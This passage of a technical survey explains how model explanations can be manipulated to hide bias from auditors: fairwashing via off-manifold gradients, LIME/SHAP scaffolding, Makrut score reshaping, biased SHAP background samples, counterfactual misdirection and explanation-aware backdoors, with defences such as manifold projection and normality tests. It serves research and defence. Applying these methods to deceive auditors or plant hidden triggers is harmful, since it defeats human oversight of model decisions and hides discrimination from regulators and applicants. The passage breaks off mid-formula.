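The two models give every real applicant the same score. For example, both give a 6 to an applicant with an income of 2. Testing them on real applicants therefore can't tell them apart, even though each appears to rely on a different feature.

The lender can make either feature look irrelevant, but not both. Adding c·(x₁ − x₂) produces the gradient (c, 3 − c), whose entries always sum to 3 because the score must still rise by 3 when both incomes rise by 1.

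Real features rarely match exactly, but a close match is almost as useful to an attacker. If the two incomes typically differ by 0.01, the two models' scores typically differ by 0.03. That difference would barely change measured accuracy, and the gradients still differ as much as they would with an exact match.

### The theorem

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version for curved manifolds and any number of features. They assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold S with d dimensions, inside an input space with D dimensions, and that d is much smaller than D. They also assume that the classifier g has bounded derivatives. For any target explanation t(x), there is then another classifier g′ such that, for every x in S,

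g′(x) = g(x) and (1/D) · Σᵢ ( hᵢ(x; g′) − tᵢ(x) )² ≤ d/D.

The manipulated classifier gives exactly the same scores on the data as the original, and the average squared distance between its explanation and the target is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues first rescale the explanations so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof uses coordinates that fit the manifold. Near any point of S, the coordinates u₁ to u_d run along the manifold, while u_{d+1} to u_D measure the departure from it and are zero on S. In the two-feature example, x₁ − x₂ is a coordinate of the latter kind. Near that point, define

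G(u) = g(u₁, …, u_d) + Σ vᵢ·uᵢ, summed over i = d+1, …, D,

where vᵢ is the slope that the attacker wants in direction i. On the manifold the sum vanishes, so G equals g, but the slope of G in direction i is vᵢ. A curved manifold needs many overlapping patches of this kind. Anders and colleagues blend them with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere, which preserves both the values and the chosen slopes on S. The attacker can now match the target exactly in D − d directions. The error comes only from the other d, each of which adds at most 1 to the sum, so the average is at most d/D.

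In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of handwritten digits whose dimensions are known exactly, because they generated each 1,024-pixel image from ten adjustable numbers. The bound is therefore 10/1,024, or about 0.01. For the two incomes, it is 1/2, which is too loose to be very informative.

A heatmap can be unconvincing even when its average error is small. If nearly all of the original gradient ran along the manifold, the attacker could not remove it, and the average error would be small only because it includes so many other directions. The attacker can get around this by making the slopes off the manifold large enough to dominate the heatmap.

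The theorem covers simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP for ReLU networks, but not Grad-CAM. It concerns functions in general, so it does not guarantee that a particular network can represent g′ or that fine-tuning will find it.

### A credit model and three sets of images

Anders and colleagues first tried the construction on a loan model with synthetic data. The original model weights gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1. The bank then adds a column for taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and adds

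1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes)

to the score. This is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. The gradient for gender, income and taxes goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender's share of the total relevance drops from 90 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, although its own slope is still 0.9.

For neural networks, nobody can write down the extra term by hand, so Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original network with the loss

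Σ ‖g(x) − g′(x)‖² + γ · Σ ‖h(x; g′) − t‖².

The first term rewards matching the original network's scores, including its mistakes, which suits an attacker who needs high agreement. Heo and colleagues had rewarded correct labels. The target t was a picture of the number 42.

They attacked small convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), and a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). The heatmaps resembled the 42 on test images too, with a structural similarity of around 0.8 (1 means identical). In the examples they show, a single manipulated network produced misleading heatmaps for simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The attack also worked against LRP with propagation rules that the theorem does not cover.

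The mean squared difference between the old and new class probabilities ranged from 0.00004 on FashionMNIST to 0.009 on CIFAR10. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. That fits MNIST and FashionMNIST, where accuracy fell by at most 0.24 points, but on CIFAR10 it fell from 92.5 per cent by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

### Projecting explanations onto the manifold

The theorem also suggests a defence, discarding the part of the explanation that the data don't determine. Anders and colleagues project each explanation onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the manifold at that input. In the two-feature example, the only such direction is (1, 1), and projecting a gradient (a, b) onto it replaces both numbers with their average, so the gradients (0, 3) and (3, 0) both become (1.5, 1.5). In general, two models with the same scores on the manifold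 have the same projected gradient, because those scores determine the slopes along the manifold.

Nobody knows the manifold of real images, so Anders and colleagues had to estimate it. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set, within a 784-dimensional space. This failed for CIFAR10, where an image's nearest neighbours show other objects instead of slight variations of the same one. For that dataset, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and made small changes to the code to find directions along the manifold. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. They can prove that the directions are right only if the autoencoder rebuilds every image perfectly, and they say the task takes a lot of computation and is challenging for datasets such as ImageNet.

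With these estimates, the projected heatmaps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. When Anders and colleagues then attacked the projected explanations directly, the explanations moved much less towards the 42 than ordinary ones had. This was still true when they raised γ from 4 to 9 on FashionMNIST. The evidence is example heatmaps and similarity plots on three small image datasets, and they did not try to corrupt the manifold estimate.

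If the estimated surface includes a direction that leads off the manifold, the attacker can use that direction again, and if it omits one that lies along the manifold, the projection deletes something the model relies on. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* points out that modern image generators can have codes almost as long as the image itself. In that case, nearly every direction counts as lying along the manifold, and the projection removes almost nothing.

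Projection also has trouble with columns that have only a few possible values. In the credit example, it turns both gradients into roughly (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), which makes gender the most relevant feature again. But this treats gender as continuous. Strictly, the applicants lie on two separate lines, one for each gender, and moving along either line doesn't change gender. Projecting onto those lines would set gender's relevance to zero, which would complete the bank's deception.

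Projection also works only if the two models' scores match on the data, but a regulator may see only probabilities. The lender can then use the softmax loophole from the previous section, described by Srinivas and Fleuret in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Suppose "grant" has the score 3·x₂ and "refuse" has the score 0. If the lender subtracts 3·x₂ from both, the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of the "grant" score becomes (0, 0), and projection can't restore it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where the Grad-CAM heatmap computed from scores changes radically while the one computed from probabilities stays the same. A regulator should therefore project the gradient of a probability or of a difference between scores.

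### Explanations that vary without an attacker

Much of an ordinary network's gradient lies off the manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured this on their generated digits by dividing the length of the gradient's projection onto the manifold by the length of the whole gradient. A normally trained network scored 0.31 on average, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Because squared lengths add up, roughly nine tenths of the network's squared gradient length lay off the manifold. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.68. They also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie along the manifold for almost half of its inputs and at right angles to it for almost half.

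Bordt and colleagues showed participants two heatmaps, one of the part of an explanation that lies along the data manifold and one of the remaining part, and asked which looked more structured. Participants chose the part along the manifold in 580 of 600 comparisons and the other part in none. But a structured heatmap may not describe the model, because a random pattern along the manifold also looks structured, as Bordt and colleagues note, and has nothing to do with the classifier.

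Retraining can also shift importance between correlated features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties). If one of two equally good models relies more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income, a faithful ranking must order the features differently for each model, while a stable one must order them the same way. They checked the proof by computer in Lean. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings.

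A dishonest lender may therefore not need a special loss. It could train the same model with many random seeds and submit the version with the most convenient explanation. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which makes correlated features tie, much as projection gives (1.5, 1.5). A regulator who receives only one model can't compute this average.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares attributions in 93,510 cases and finds that models with equivalent predictions can have different explanations, especially when they belong to different families, such as linear models and decision trees. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that explanations of single predictions can't be informative for arbitrarily complex functions, even when the person providing them is honest.

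### Which of two matching features does a model use?

Researchers disagree about whether a model can be said to use only one of two features, x₁ and x₂, when they are always equal. The answer determines whether the explanation (3, 0) is false or only different.

One camp holds that there is a fact about which feature a model uses, and that an experiment on the model reveals it. When x₁ is set to 5 and x₂ to 1, the original model returns 3 and the modified one returns 15, so the original uses x₂ and the modified one uses x₁. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends this interventional view, arguing that attributions should rest on what happens when someone sets an input to a value, rather than on what usually accompanies that value in the data. *Null importance* (2026) similarly defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution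 of the response unchanged. By this standard, the explanations (0, 3) and (3, 0) are each true of their own model, and the lender has replaced the model rather than falsified an explanation.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, provide some support for this view from language models. They extend the argument of Anders and colleagues to a network's internal activations, and prove that observing activations on ordinary text does not in general determine what will happen when someone alters them. For a fixed model with known weights, however, the gradients determine the effect of a small alteration. When they switched off single internal features, predictions based on the gradient were right about whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions based on correlations.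 A model's behaviour away from the data can therefore be definite even when the data do not determine it.

The other side replies that no applicant has an employer's figure of 5 and a tax figure of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that an explanation should reflect the information a feature carries rather than its place in a formula. If the other columns determine gender, a lender can replace gender in the formula with an expression calculated from those columns. The new model doesn't mention gender, but it makes the same decisions and has the same bias.

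Frye and colleagues tested this on census data by fine-tuning an income model to suppress its dependence on sex. The new model matched the original's predictions on 98.5 per cent of the data, compared with about 90 per cent when Dimanov and colleagues hid a model's dependence on gender in similar data. Ordinary Shapley values, which mix values from different people, put the importance of sex at zero for the new model. On-manifold Shapley values, which fill in missing features only with values that realistically accompany the known ones, gave similar explanations for both models.

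The two-feature example shows how the methods differ. For an applicant whose income exceeds the average by 1, ordinary Shapley values are (0, 3) for the original model and (3, 0) for the modified one. On-manifold values are (1.5, 1.5) for both, because knowing either income reveals the other. The on-manifold values match the projected gradient here only because both columns use the same unit. If the employer's figure were always twice the tax figure, projection would turn (0, 3) into (1.2, 0.6), while the on-manifold Shapley values would stay equal. The even split in the projected gradient therefore isn't evidence that the model uses both features equally, and the data support only their combined effect.

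*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the on-manifold view a requirement, so models that agree on the data must receive identical attributions. Its test case is nearly the same as the two-incomes example. Adding a term that is zero on the data raised the first feature's score from 0 to 0.20 under a version of SHAP, and from 0 to 0.25 under simple gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had resisted Heo and colleagues' attack, but averaging over nearby inputs doesn't help when the added term has the same slope everywhere. The paper also requires that a feature receive zero if it adds nothing once the other features are known. Taken literally, this would give both incomes zero, since each makes the other redundant, and leave nothing to account for the score.

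One drawback of on-manifold explanations is that they can credit a feature the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the on-manifold method still gave that index some importance because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They conclude that the right method depends on the question. Using data from a lending site, they had hypothetical applicants change the features that each explanation ranked highest. Changes guided by interventional explanations lowered the predicted risk of default much more, because those explanations identified inputs that affected the model's output. In a simulated search for genes that affect a drug response, the on-manifold method found more of the true causes.

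*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that sets features by intervention but discards any altered input too far from the data. This works when enough altered inputs remain realistic. If two incomes always match, the method keeps only inputs where they are nearly equal, so it again splits the credit evenly between them.

The lender's regulator should choose the type of explanation that fits the legal rule. If the law forbids the model from using gender as an input, the regulator needs an interventional explanation, and a model that no longer uses gender complies. If the law forbids decisions that track gender through other columns, an on-manifold explanation is more useful, though it may also flag a model whose legitimate inputs merely correlate with gender. In the bank's credit model, the huge slopes for income and taxes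 are real, but they matter only for applicants who can't exist, so a ranking that puts gender last describes the formula accurately but is misleading about decisions on real applicants.

Some manipulated explanations are false even on the interventional view, as the pixel-removal test by Heo and colleagues showed for DenseNet121.

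## Are explanation methods that only query the model harder to fool?

LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so an attacker can't mislead them by changing the slope of a score and leaving its value alone. A regulator can check some outputs against known answers, but both methods explain a model largely from its outputs on artificial inputs, for which nobody has a known answer. Changing the weights works against these methods to some extent, since LIME was among the six methods that Dimanov and colleagues misled by fine-tuning. Other attacks leave the weights unchanged. These weaknesses also matter outside research, because Amazon's SageMaker Clarify service offers SHAP explanations to its customers, as *XposedMIA* (2026) notes.

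### How LIME builds an explanation

To explain one decision, LIME goes through four steps.

1. It makes altered copies of the input. For a loan application, it adds random noise to the entries. For a photograph, it divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and paints some of them grey.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score of the class that the model originally predicted. According to Noppel, the default is about 2,000 queries.
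3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model g to the weighted copies, and the coefficients of g are the explanation.

The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(x′) · ( f(x′) − g(x′) )² + Ω(g), summed over the copies x′,

where f(x′) is the model's score for a copy and π(x′) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short. If gender ends up with a coefficient of 0.3, then near this applicant, changing gender from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.3.

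### Why SHAP needs background data

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP for arbitrary models, minimises an expression of the same form but takes the weights from game theory. It also makes its copies differently. To measure what income contributes, SHAP needs the model's output without the applicant's income, but the model requires a number in every column, so SHAP fills in incomes from a background sample and averages the outputs. A feature's attribution is the change in output when the applicant's own value replaces the background values, averaged over every order in which the features could be filled in.

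The attributions always add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction for the background sample. Suppose a rule grants a loan (1) to every man and refuses one (0) to every woman. If 69 per cent of the background sample are men, as in the German Credit data, the average prediction is 0.69. For a man, gender receives 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and every other feature receives zero. For a woman, gender receives −0.69. If the background sample contained only men, gender would receive zero in a man's explanation, even though the rule is the same.

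### A harmless rule for artificial inputs

Adding noise to each column separately breaks the relationships between columns. If every real applicant pays 40 per cent of income in tax, a copy with a higher income and lower taxes doesn't resemble any of them. Slack and colleagues compressed the COMPAS records and LIME's copies to two dimensions and found that their distributions were clearly different. Because the copies lie off the data manifold, the lender can choose how the model behaves there without affecting any real applicant.

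The attack that Slack and colleagues built on this, called scaffolding, combines a biased rule f, a harmless rule ψ and a detector that separates real inputs from artificial ones. The deployed model is

e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), on real records and on copies made the way the explanation method makes them. Real applicants receive the biased decision, but most of LIME's copies go to ψ, so LIME's linear model describes ψ.

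Scaffolding doesn't require the attacker to change weights or compute gradients, so the biased rule can be a neural network, a decision tree or a single line of code. But the deployed system contains a detector and a second rule, which a regulator with access to the code could find. Scaffolding therefore suits a lender that lets the regulator submit applications but keeps the model private.

### How often the protected feature disappeared

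Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and German Credit. COMPAS contains 6,172 defendants, 51 per cent of them African-American. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities and whether their rate of violent crime is above the median, with the white share of the population as the protected feature. The biased rule used only race or gender. The harmless rule used one or two decoys on the first two datasets, where a decoy is an added column of random values unrelated to race. On German Credit, it used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

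They built each model on 90 per cent of the data and explained its predictions for the other 10 per cent. The table shows how often the protected feature no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the attacked model's predictions matched those of the biased rule on real inputs.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost first place, LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
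| Lost first place, SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Lost first place, SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | – |
| Agreement rate, attack on LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement rate, attack on SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

LIME ranked the protected feature second or third only about as often as any irrelevant column. For one defendant, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and the coefficient for the decoy from 0.0 to 0.42.

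SHAP was harder to fool, particularly with two decoys. Slack and colleagues explain this by SHAP's rule that the attributions must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature is clearly the most informative, SHAP spreads that total over several features, and some of it goes to race. Slack and colleagues go further than these figures in the paper's introduction, where they state that neither method flagged the protected attribute as important for any test case.

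The attack on SHAP also removed some of the bias it was supposed to hide. If the decoy is a coin toss, the harmless rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance. The attacked model disagreed with the biased rule on 25 per cent of communities, which implies that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for artificial inputs and sent them to the harmless rule. On COMPAS, the same reasoning gives a little under a fifth of the defendants.

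### The accuracy of the detector

Slack and colleagues then varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measuring it by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Against LIME, the attack needed a fairly good detector, but above an F1 score of about 0.8, race almost never appeared as the most important feature. Against SHAP, the attack began to have an effect at about 0.45 and improved gradually, but it hid race completely only when the detector was very accurate. SHAP's copies are probably harder to recognise because each entry in them comes from either the applicant or the background data.

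The attacker doesn't need to know the regulator's exact settings. Slack and colleagues changed how LIME measures distance and how quickly its weights fall off, and the attack worked equally well. It also worked when SHAP used 5 or 15 typical records as its background instead of the 10 the attacker had assumed, and a background of zeros made the attack stronger.

The choice of method matters more. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP fooled LIME only sometimes. This suggests running both, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes combining them as a defence, but an attacker can prepare for both. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) trained detectors on the altered copies of inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, and attacked models that recognise phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. In the shop model, the feature to be hidden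 had always ranked third under LIME, and after the attack it fell out of the top five. SHAP had ranked it first more than 60 per cent of the time, and ranked it lower after the attack.

### Detecting the switch between rules

Similar applicants should usually receive the same decision. Scaffolding violates this because it may send a slightly altered copy of a real applicant to a different rule and return a different decision. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, turned this into a test for a regulator that has its own collection of realistic cases and sees only final decisions, without scores.

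For each input, the test finds the nearest realistic cases and the model's decisions on them. It then calculates

normality = d_other / (d_other + d_same),

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and d_other the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. Suppose the model grants a loan to an artificial applicant whose granted neighbours are at distance 1 and whose refused neighbours are at distance 3. The normality is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the model refused the same applicant, it would be 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

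To decide whether a model is using scaffolding, Carmichael and Scheirer compare the normality of real cases with that of the explanation method's copies. Their detection score is the area between the two cumulative distributions, which in effect measures how much lower the copies score on average. They repeated the attacks of Slack and colleagues and obtained these detection scores:

| Data | LIME, honest | LIME, attacked | SHAP, honest | SHAP, attacked |
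|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates all the attacked models from all the honest ones. With LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the scores, but a regulator must choose a threshold for a new dataset in advance. For LIME, that choice looks close to guesswork, because an honest model for COMPAS scores almost as high as an attacked one for Communities and Crime. LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even honest models behave erratically on them.

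The same normality score helps recover the hidden features. Before fitting an explanation, the defence discards every copy whose normality is unusually low compared with real cases, and generates new copies until it has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer used rank correlation to measure how well each explanation ranked the features that the model really used. Even a perfect explanation scores well below 1 on this measure, because the model uses one feature and the explanation still has to rank all the others. On COMPAS, LIME scored 0.31 for the honest model, 0.10 for the model with two decoys, and 0.31 again with the defence. On German Credit, SHAP scored 0.24, 0.12 and 0.27. On Communities and Crime, SHAP scored only 0.08 for the honest model, so the attack had little room to lower the score.

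The defence needs little data. On COMPAS, the normality scores hardly got worse when Carmichael and Scheirer used only a tenth of the records. However, it needs many queries, because the detection score stabilised only with more than 1,000 copies per case. They tested it against the original scaffolding attack, with biased rules that use a single feature, but not against an attacker who knew about the test and chose a harmless rule that would pass it.

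A regulator could also prevent the attack by using more realistic copies, which are harder for the detector to distinguish from real inputs. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) takes this approach with LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer mention several others, including a version of SHAP that takes its background data from similar applicants. Noppel describes POMELO, which uses a generative model to produce complete, realistic images instead of greying out patches. Its drawback is that the explanations depend on the generative model as well as on the classifier. Unrealistic copies can mislead even without an attacker. When LIME painted patches of portrait photographs black, the classifier predicted black hair disproportionately often.

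### Changing the scores and keeping the decisions

If the regulator had a guarantee that every query reaches the same single network, with no detector and no second rule, that would rule out scaffolding. It would not rule out Makrut, an attack that Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) present in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*. Like the fine-tuning attacks on saliency maps, Makrut changes the network's weights, but it targets the network's scores on LIME's altered copies of an input rather than its gradients.

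LIME fits its linear model to scores, while people usually judge a classifier by its final decisions. Suppose the lender grants a loan whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Two versions of an application differ only in gender. The version with gender 1 scores 0.9 and the version with gender 0 scores 0.6, so both get the loan. A line through these two points is

score = 0.6 + 0.3 · gender.

Now the lender retrains the network so that the two scores change places. Both versions still get the loan, but the line is

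score = 0.9 − 0.3 · gender,

and LIME reports that the model favours the other gender. If the lender moves both scores to 0.75 instead, the slope is zero and gender disappears from the explanation.

The lender can use the same freedom when the decision does depend on gender. If the man scores 0.8 and the woman 0.3, only he gets the loan, and the slope is 0.5. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same decisions with a slope of only 0.02. The regulator could detect some of this by comparing scores with outcomes. If the scores are meant as probabilities of repayment, about 51 per cent of the applicants who score 0.51 should repay. Makrut changes the probabilities while keeping the decisions the same, whereas the softmax loophole changed only the gradients of the scores fed into the softmax and left the probabilities as they were.

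Mia and Pritom describe an attacker who fine-tunes the network with a loss like that of Heo and colleagues, but with a penalty that pulls the scores on LIME's copies towards values that produce the desired explanation.

Noppel's dissertation describes three versions of the attack. The first makes explanations uninformative for every input by suppressing whichever features were relevant before. The second, fairwashing, suppresses only the protected features. The third changes the explanation only when the input contains a trigger, moving the relevance from the trigger to the opposite corner of the image. Hegde and colleagues evaluated the attacks on COMPAS and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The attacks also worked with other ways of dividing an image into patches and blanking them out. They succeeded against SHAP too and, with slight changes, against RISE, a method that explains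 an image by covering random parts of it.

Mia and Pritom repeated the fairwashing version on their four security datasets and report that it worked on all of them, especially when the feature to be hidden had been the most important one. In their detailed example, a small neural network detects intrusions in about 9,500 network sessions, and a record of failed logins stands in for a protected attribute. The attack reduced that feature's average relevance under LIME from 0.35 to 0.14, moving it from first place to third. The model's F1 score fell from 82.1 to 76.9 per cent, but F1 scores on the other datasets stayed about the same.

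In theory, Makrut doesn't have to change any decisions, so a loss of five points means the network in this example didn't fully separate its scores from its decisions. Mia and Pritom suggest that the large number of categorical columns, and the way LIME treats them, caused the loss. A regulator who reads past the top feature would also still see the one in third place.

A regulator could close the gap that Makrut exploits by fitting LIME to final decisions, coded as 0 and 1, instead of scores. That would not stop scaffolding, which changes the decisions on artificial inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer's test uses only decisions, so it should miss a Makrut attack that leaves every decision unchanged.

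Mia and Pritom also tested an attack that rearranges scores without any retraining. It starts from a model that ignores the protected feature and swaps the scores of candidates ranked next to each other, depending on their group. In a phishing detection test, the protected feature had an average SHAP value of 0.1 in an openly biased model, the second highest of any feature. With the swaps, the value was close to zero. LIME gave similar results. The attack probably works because both methods explain one candidate's score at a time, while the bias lies in who is ranked above whom. More aggressive swapping made the bias visible again.

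### Choosing SHAP's background sample

SHAP can also be fooled without changing the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) do this in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* by manipulating the background sample. They consider an audit of why a model treats two groups differently, for example why women receive fewer loans than men. SHAP can divide this difference among the features by explaining the women's predictions against a background sample of men.

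How much of the difference is attributed to gender depends on which men are in the sample. Suppose a model refuses loans to women with low incomes (output 0) and grants them to everybody else (output 1). A woman with a low income differs only in gender from a man who also has a low income, so when the two are compared, gender receives the whole difference of −1.

She differs from a man with a high income in both features. If SHAP changes his gender first, a woman with a high income still gets the loan, and the prediction drops when SHAP changes the income. If SHAP changes his income first, he still gets the loan, and the prediction drops when SHAP changes the gender. Averaged over the two orders, gender and income each receive −0.5. A lender can therefore halve the apparent role of gender by filling the background sample with high-income men, and the attributions still add up to −1.

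A regulator would notice if every man in the sample were rich. Laberge and colleagues therefore look for a sample that reduces the protected feature's importance as far as possible while resembling the full data. They measure resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a data point further takes more effort. An efficient algorithm can solve this problem exactly. The regulator can check the sample by using a statistical test to compare the model's outputs on it with those on a random sample, but Laberge and colleagues report that their attack reduced the protected feature's importance without being detected.

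When Mia and Pritom repeated the attack, its effect depended on the version of SHAP. For a logistic regression on the intrusion data, explained with the version for linear models, they report a 200 per cent reduction in the protected feature's importance, which means that the attribution changed sign but kept its magnitude. A regulator checking whether the feature matters would still see that it does, and would be wrong only about the direction of its effect. With Kernel SHAP and the version for decision trees, the protected feature's importance stayed stable while that of other features changed.

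This attack works only if the lender supplies the background data. A regulator that samples the background data from a dataset it trusts avoids this attack but is still exposed to scaffolding and Makrut.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some lenders give rejected applicants counterfactual explanations instead of relevance scores. These tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income higher by 2,000. A regulator can use them to check fairness by comparing how large a change men and women need.

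*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model can pass this check while favouring one group. The attacker trains a neural network so that the explanation method recommends changes of similar size to both groups. But when the lender adds a small, fixed shift to an application, the method finds a much smaller change that would secure the loan. The lender does this only for members of the favoured group. On data about loans and violent crime, the shift made the recommended change up to 20 times smaller. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) presents this attack alongside scaffolding. Unlike scaffolding, this attack changes the model's weights, but it does so to misdirect the explanation method's search, not to alter relevance scores.

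The attack depends on an imperfect search. The explanation methods start from the application and move step by step towards a favourable decision, so they may stop at a larger change than necessary. The attacker trains the network so that this happens for ordinary applications but not for shifted ones. If the search always found the smallest sufficient change, the attack would fail, because moving an applicant by a distance s can change the distance to the nearest successful application by at most s. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* therefore recommends methods that guarantee the best solution.

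The attack worked on four methods: the original one by Wachter and colleagues, a variant that changes fewer features, one guided by typical examples of each class, and DiCE, which returns several different suggestions. These usually follow the model's gradient, so they aren't strictly query-only. *XposedMIA* describes a query-only alternative, Growing Spheres, which samples from larger and larger regions around the application until it finds a point that gets a different decision. It doesn't use the gradient, so it would probably be harder to misdirect. The attack experiments covered only neural networks and assumed that the lender knew which explanation method the regulator would use.

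## Can false explanations be kept hidden until a trigger appears?

If an attack changes the explanation of every input, anyone who reads enough explanations may notice. An attacker can lower this risk with a backdoor, which leaves the explanations of ordinary inputs almost unchanged and produces false ones only when an input contains a trigger.

Ordinary backdoors change predictions. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small sticker, and a target class, then adds the sticker to some training images and labels them as the target class. The network still learns to classify ordinary images because most of its training data are correct, but it also learns to associate the sticker with the target class. Tests on images without the sticker don't reveal this association. *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) mentions a traffic sign classifier that misread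 stop signs when they carried a sticker.

Because the sticker decides the prediction, a truthful saliency map should highlight it. Noppel and colleagues therefore developed explanation-aware backdoors, in which the trigger also controls the explanation. The false explanation is h(x ⊕ τ; θ′), where x ⊕ τ is the input x with the trigger τ added. Baniecki and Biecek classify these backdoors as attacks on both the model and the data. The attacker changes the model once, then adds the same trigger to any input.

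A trigger would do little for a lender who wants to hide a gender bias. The regulator chooses the test applications, which would not contain the trigger, so the explanations would show the role of gender. A backdoor is more useful to someone who controls a few of the inputs and wants the model to treat those differently. Suppose a dishonest supplier cheats the lender by selling it a model with a backdoor and secretly selling loan approvals to applicants. Applicants who pay the supplier enter an agreed combination of harmless answers on the form. The model then approves their loans, and the explanations attribute the approvals to their income.

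A combination of input values can serve as a trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) trained a small network to predict credit card defaults. For ordinary customers, the explanation ranked credit limit and payment history highest. When education and marital status were both "unknown", it ranked sex highest.

### How one model can hold two explanations

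The example of the two incomes shows why this is possible. There, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the original score is 3·x₂. Suppose the lender grants a loan if the score exceeds 10. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 6 and is refused.

Let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and let s(t) be a switch that is 0 up to t = 0.4, rises to 1 between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6, and stays at 1 after that. The supplier can use this switch to build three models. The last column gives each model's gradient with respect to x₁, x₂ and t when the trigger is present.

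| Attack | Score | Applicant with income 2 and trigger | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3·x₂ | 6, refused | (0, 3, 0) |
| Prediction-preserving | 3·x₂ + s(t)·3·(x₁ − x₂) | 6, refused | (3, 0, 0) |
| Explanation-preserving | 3·x₂ + s(t)·100 | 106, granted | (0, 3, 0) |
| Dual | 3·x₂ + s(t)·(3·(x₁ − x₂) + 100) | 106, granted | (3, 0, 0) |

Without the trigger, all four models give the same score and the same gradient. When the trigger is present, the gradient for t is still zero, because the switch is flat at both 0 and 1. The explanation therefore never gives the trigger any weight, even when the trigger alone decides the loan.

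A query-only explanation method would expose the explanation-preserving model, because some of the method's altered copies of the input would lack the trigger and get a refusal. Attackers can also prepare for such methods. For example, one version of Makrut moves relevance away from a trigger.

### Two early constructions

Building a switch into a deep network by hand is harder than building one into this formula, but Viering and colleagues did so by adding a branch to VGG-16 that detects a smiley sticker. The branch produces one additional activation map, which is zero everywhere if there is no sticker and has very large values where there is one. This map dominates the Grad-CAM heatmap if its weight, which is its average gradient, is also large.

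To get a large weight without changing the predictions, Viering and colleagues added the following quantity to the score of every class:

G = ε · (c·S mod 1),

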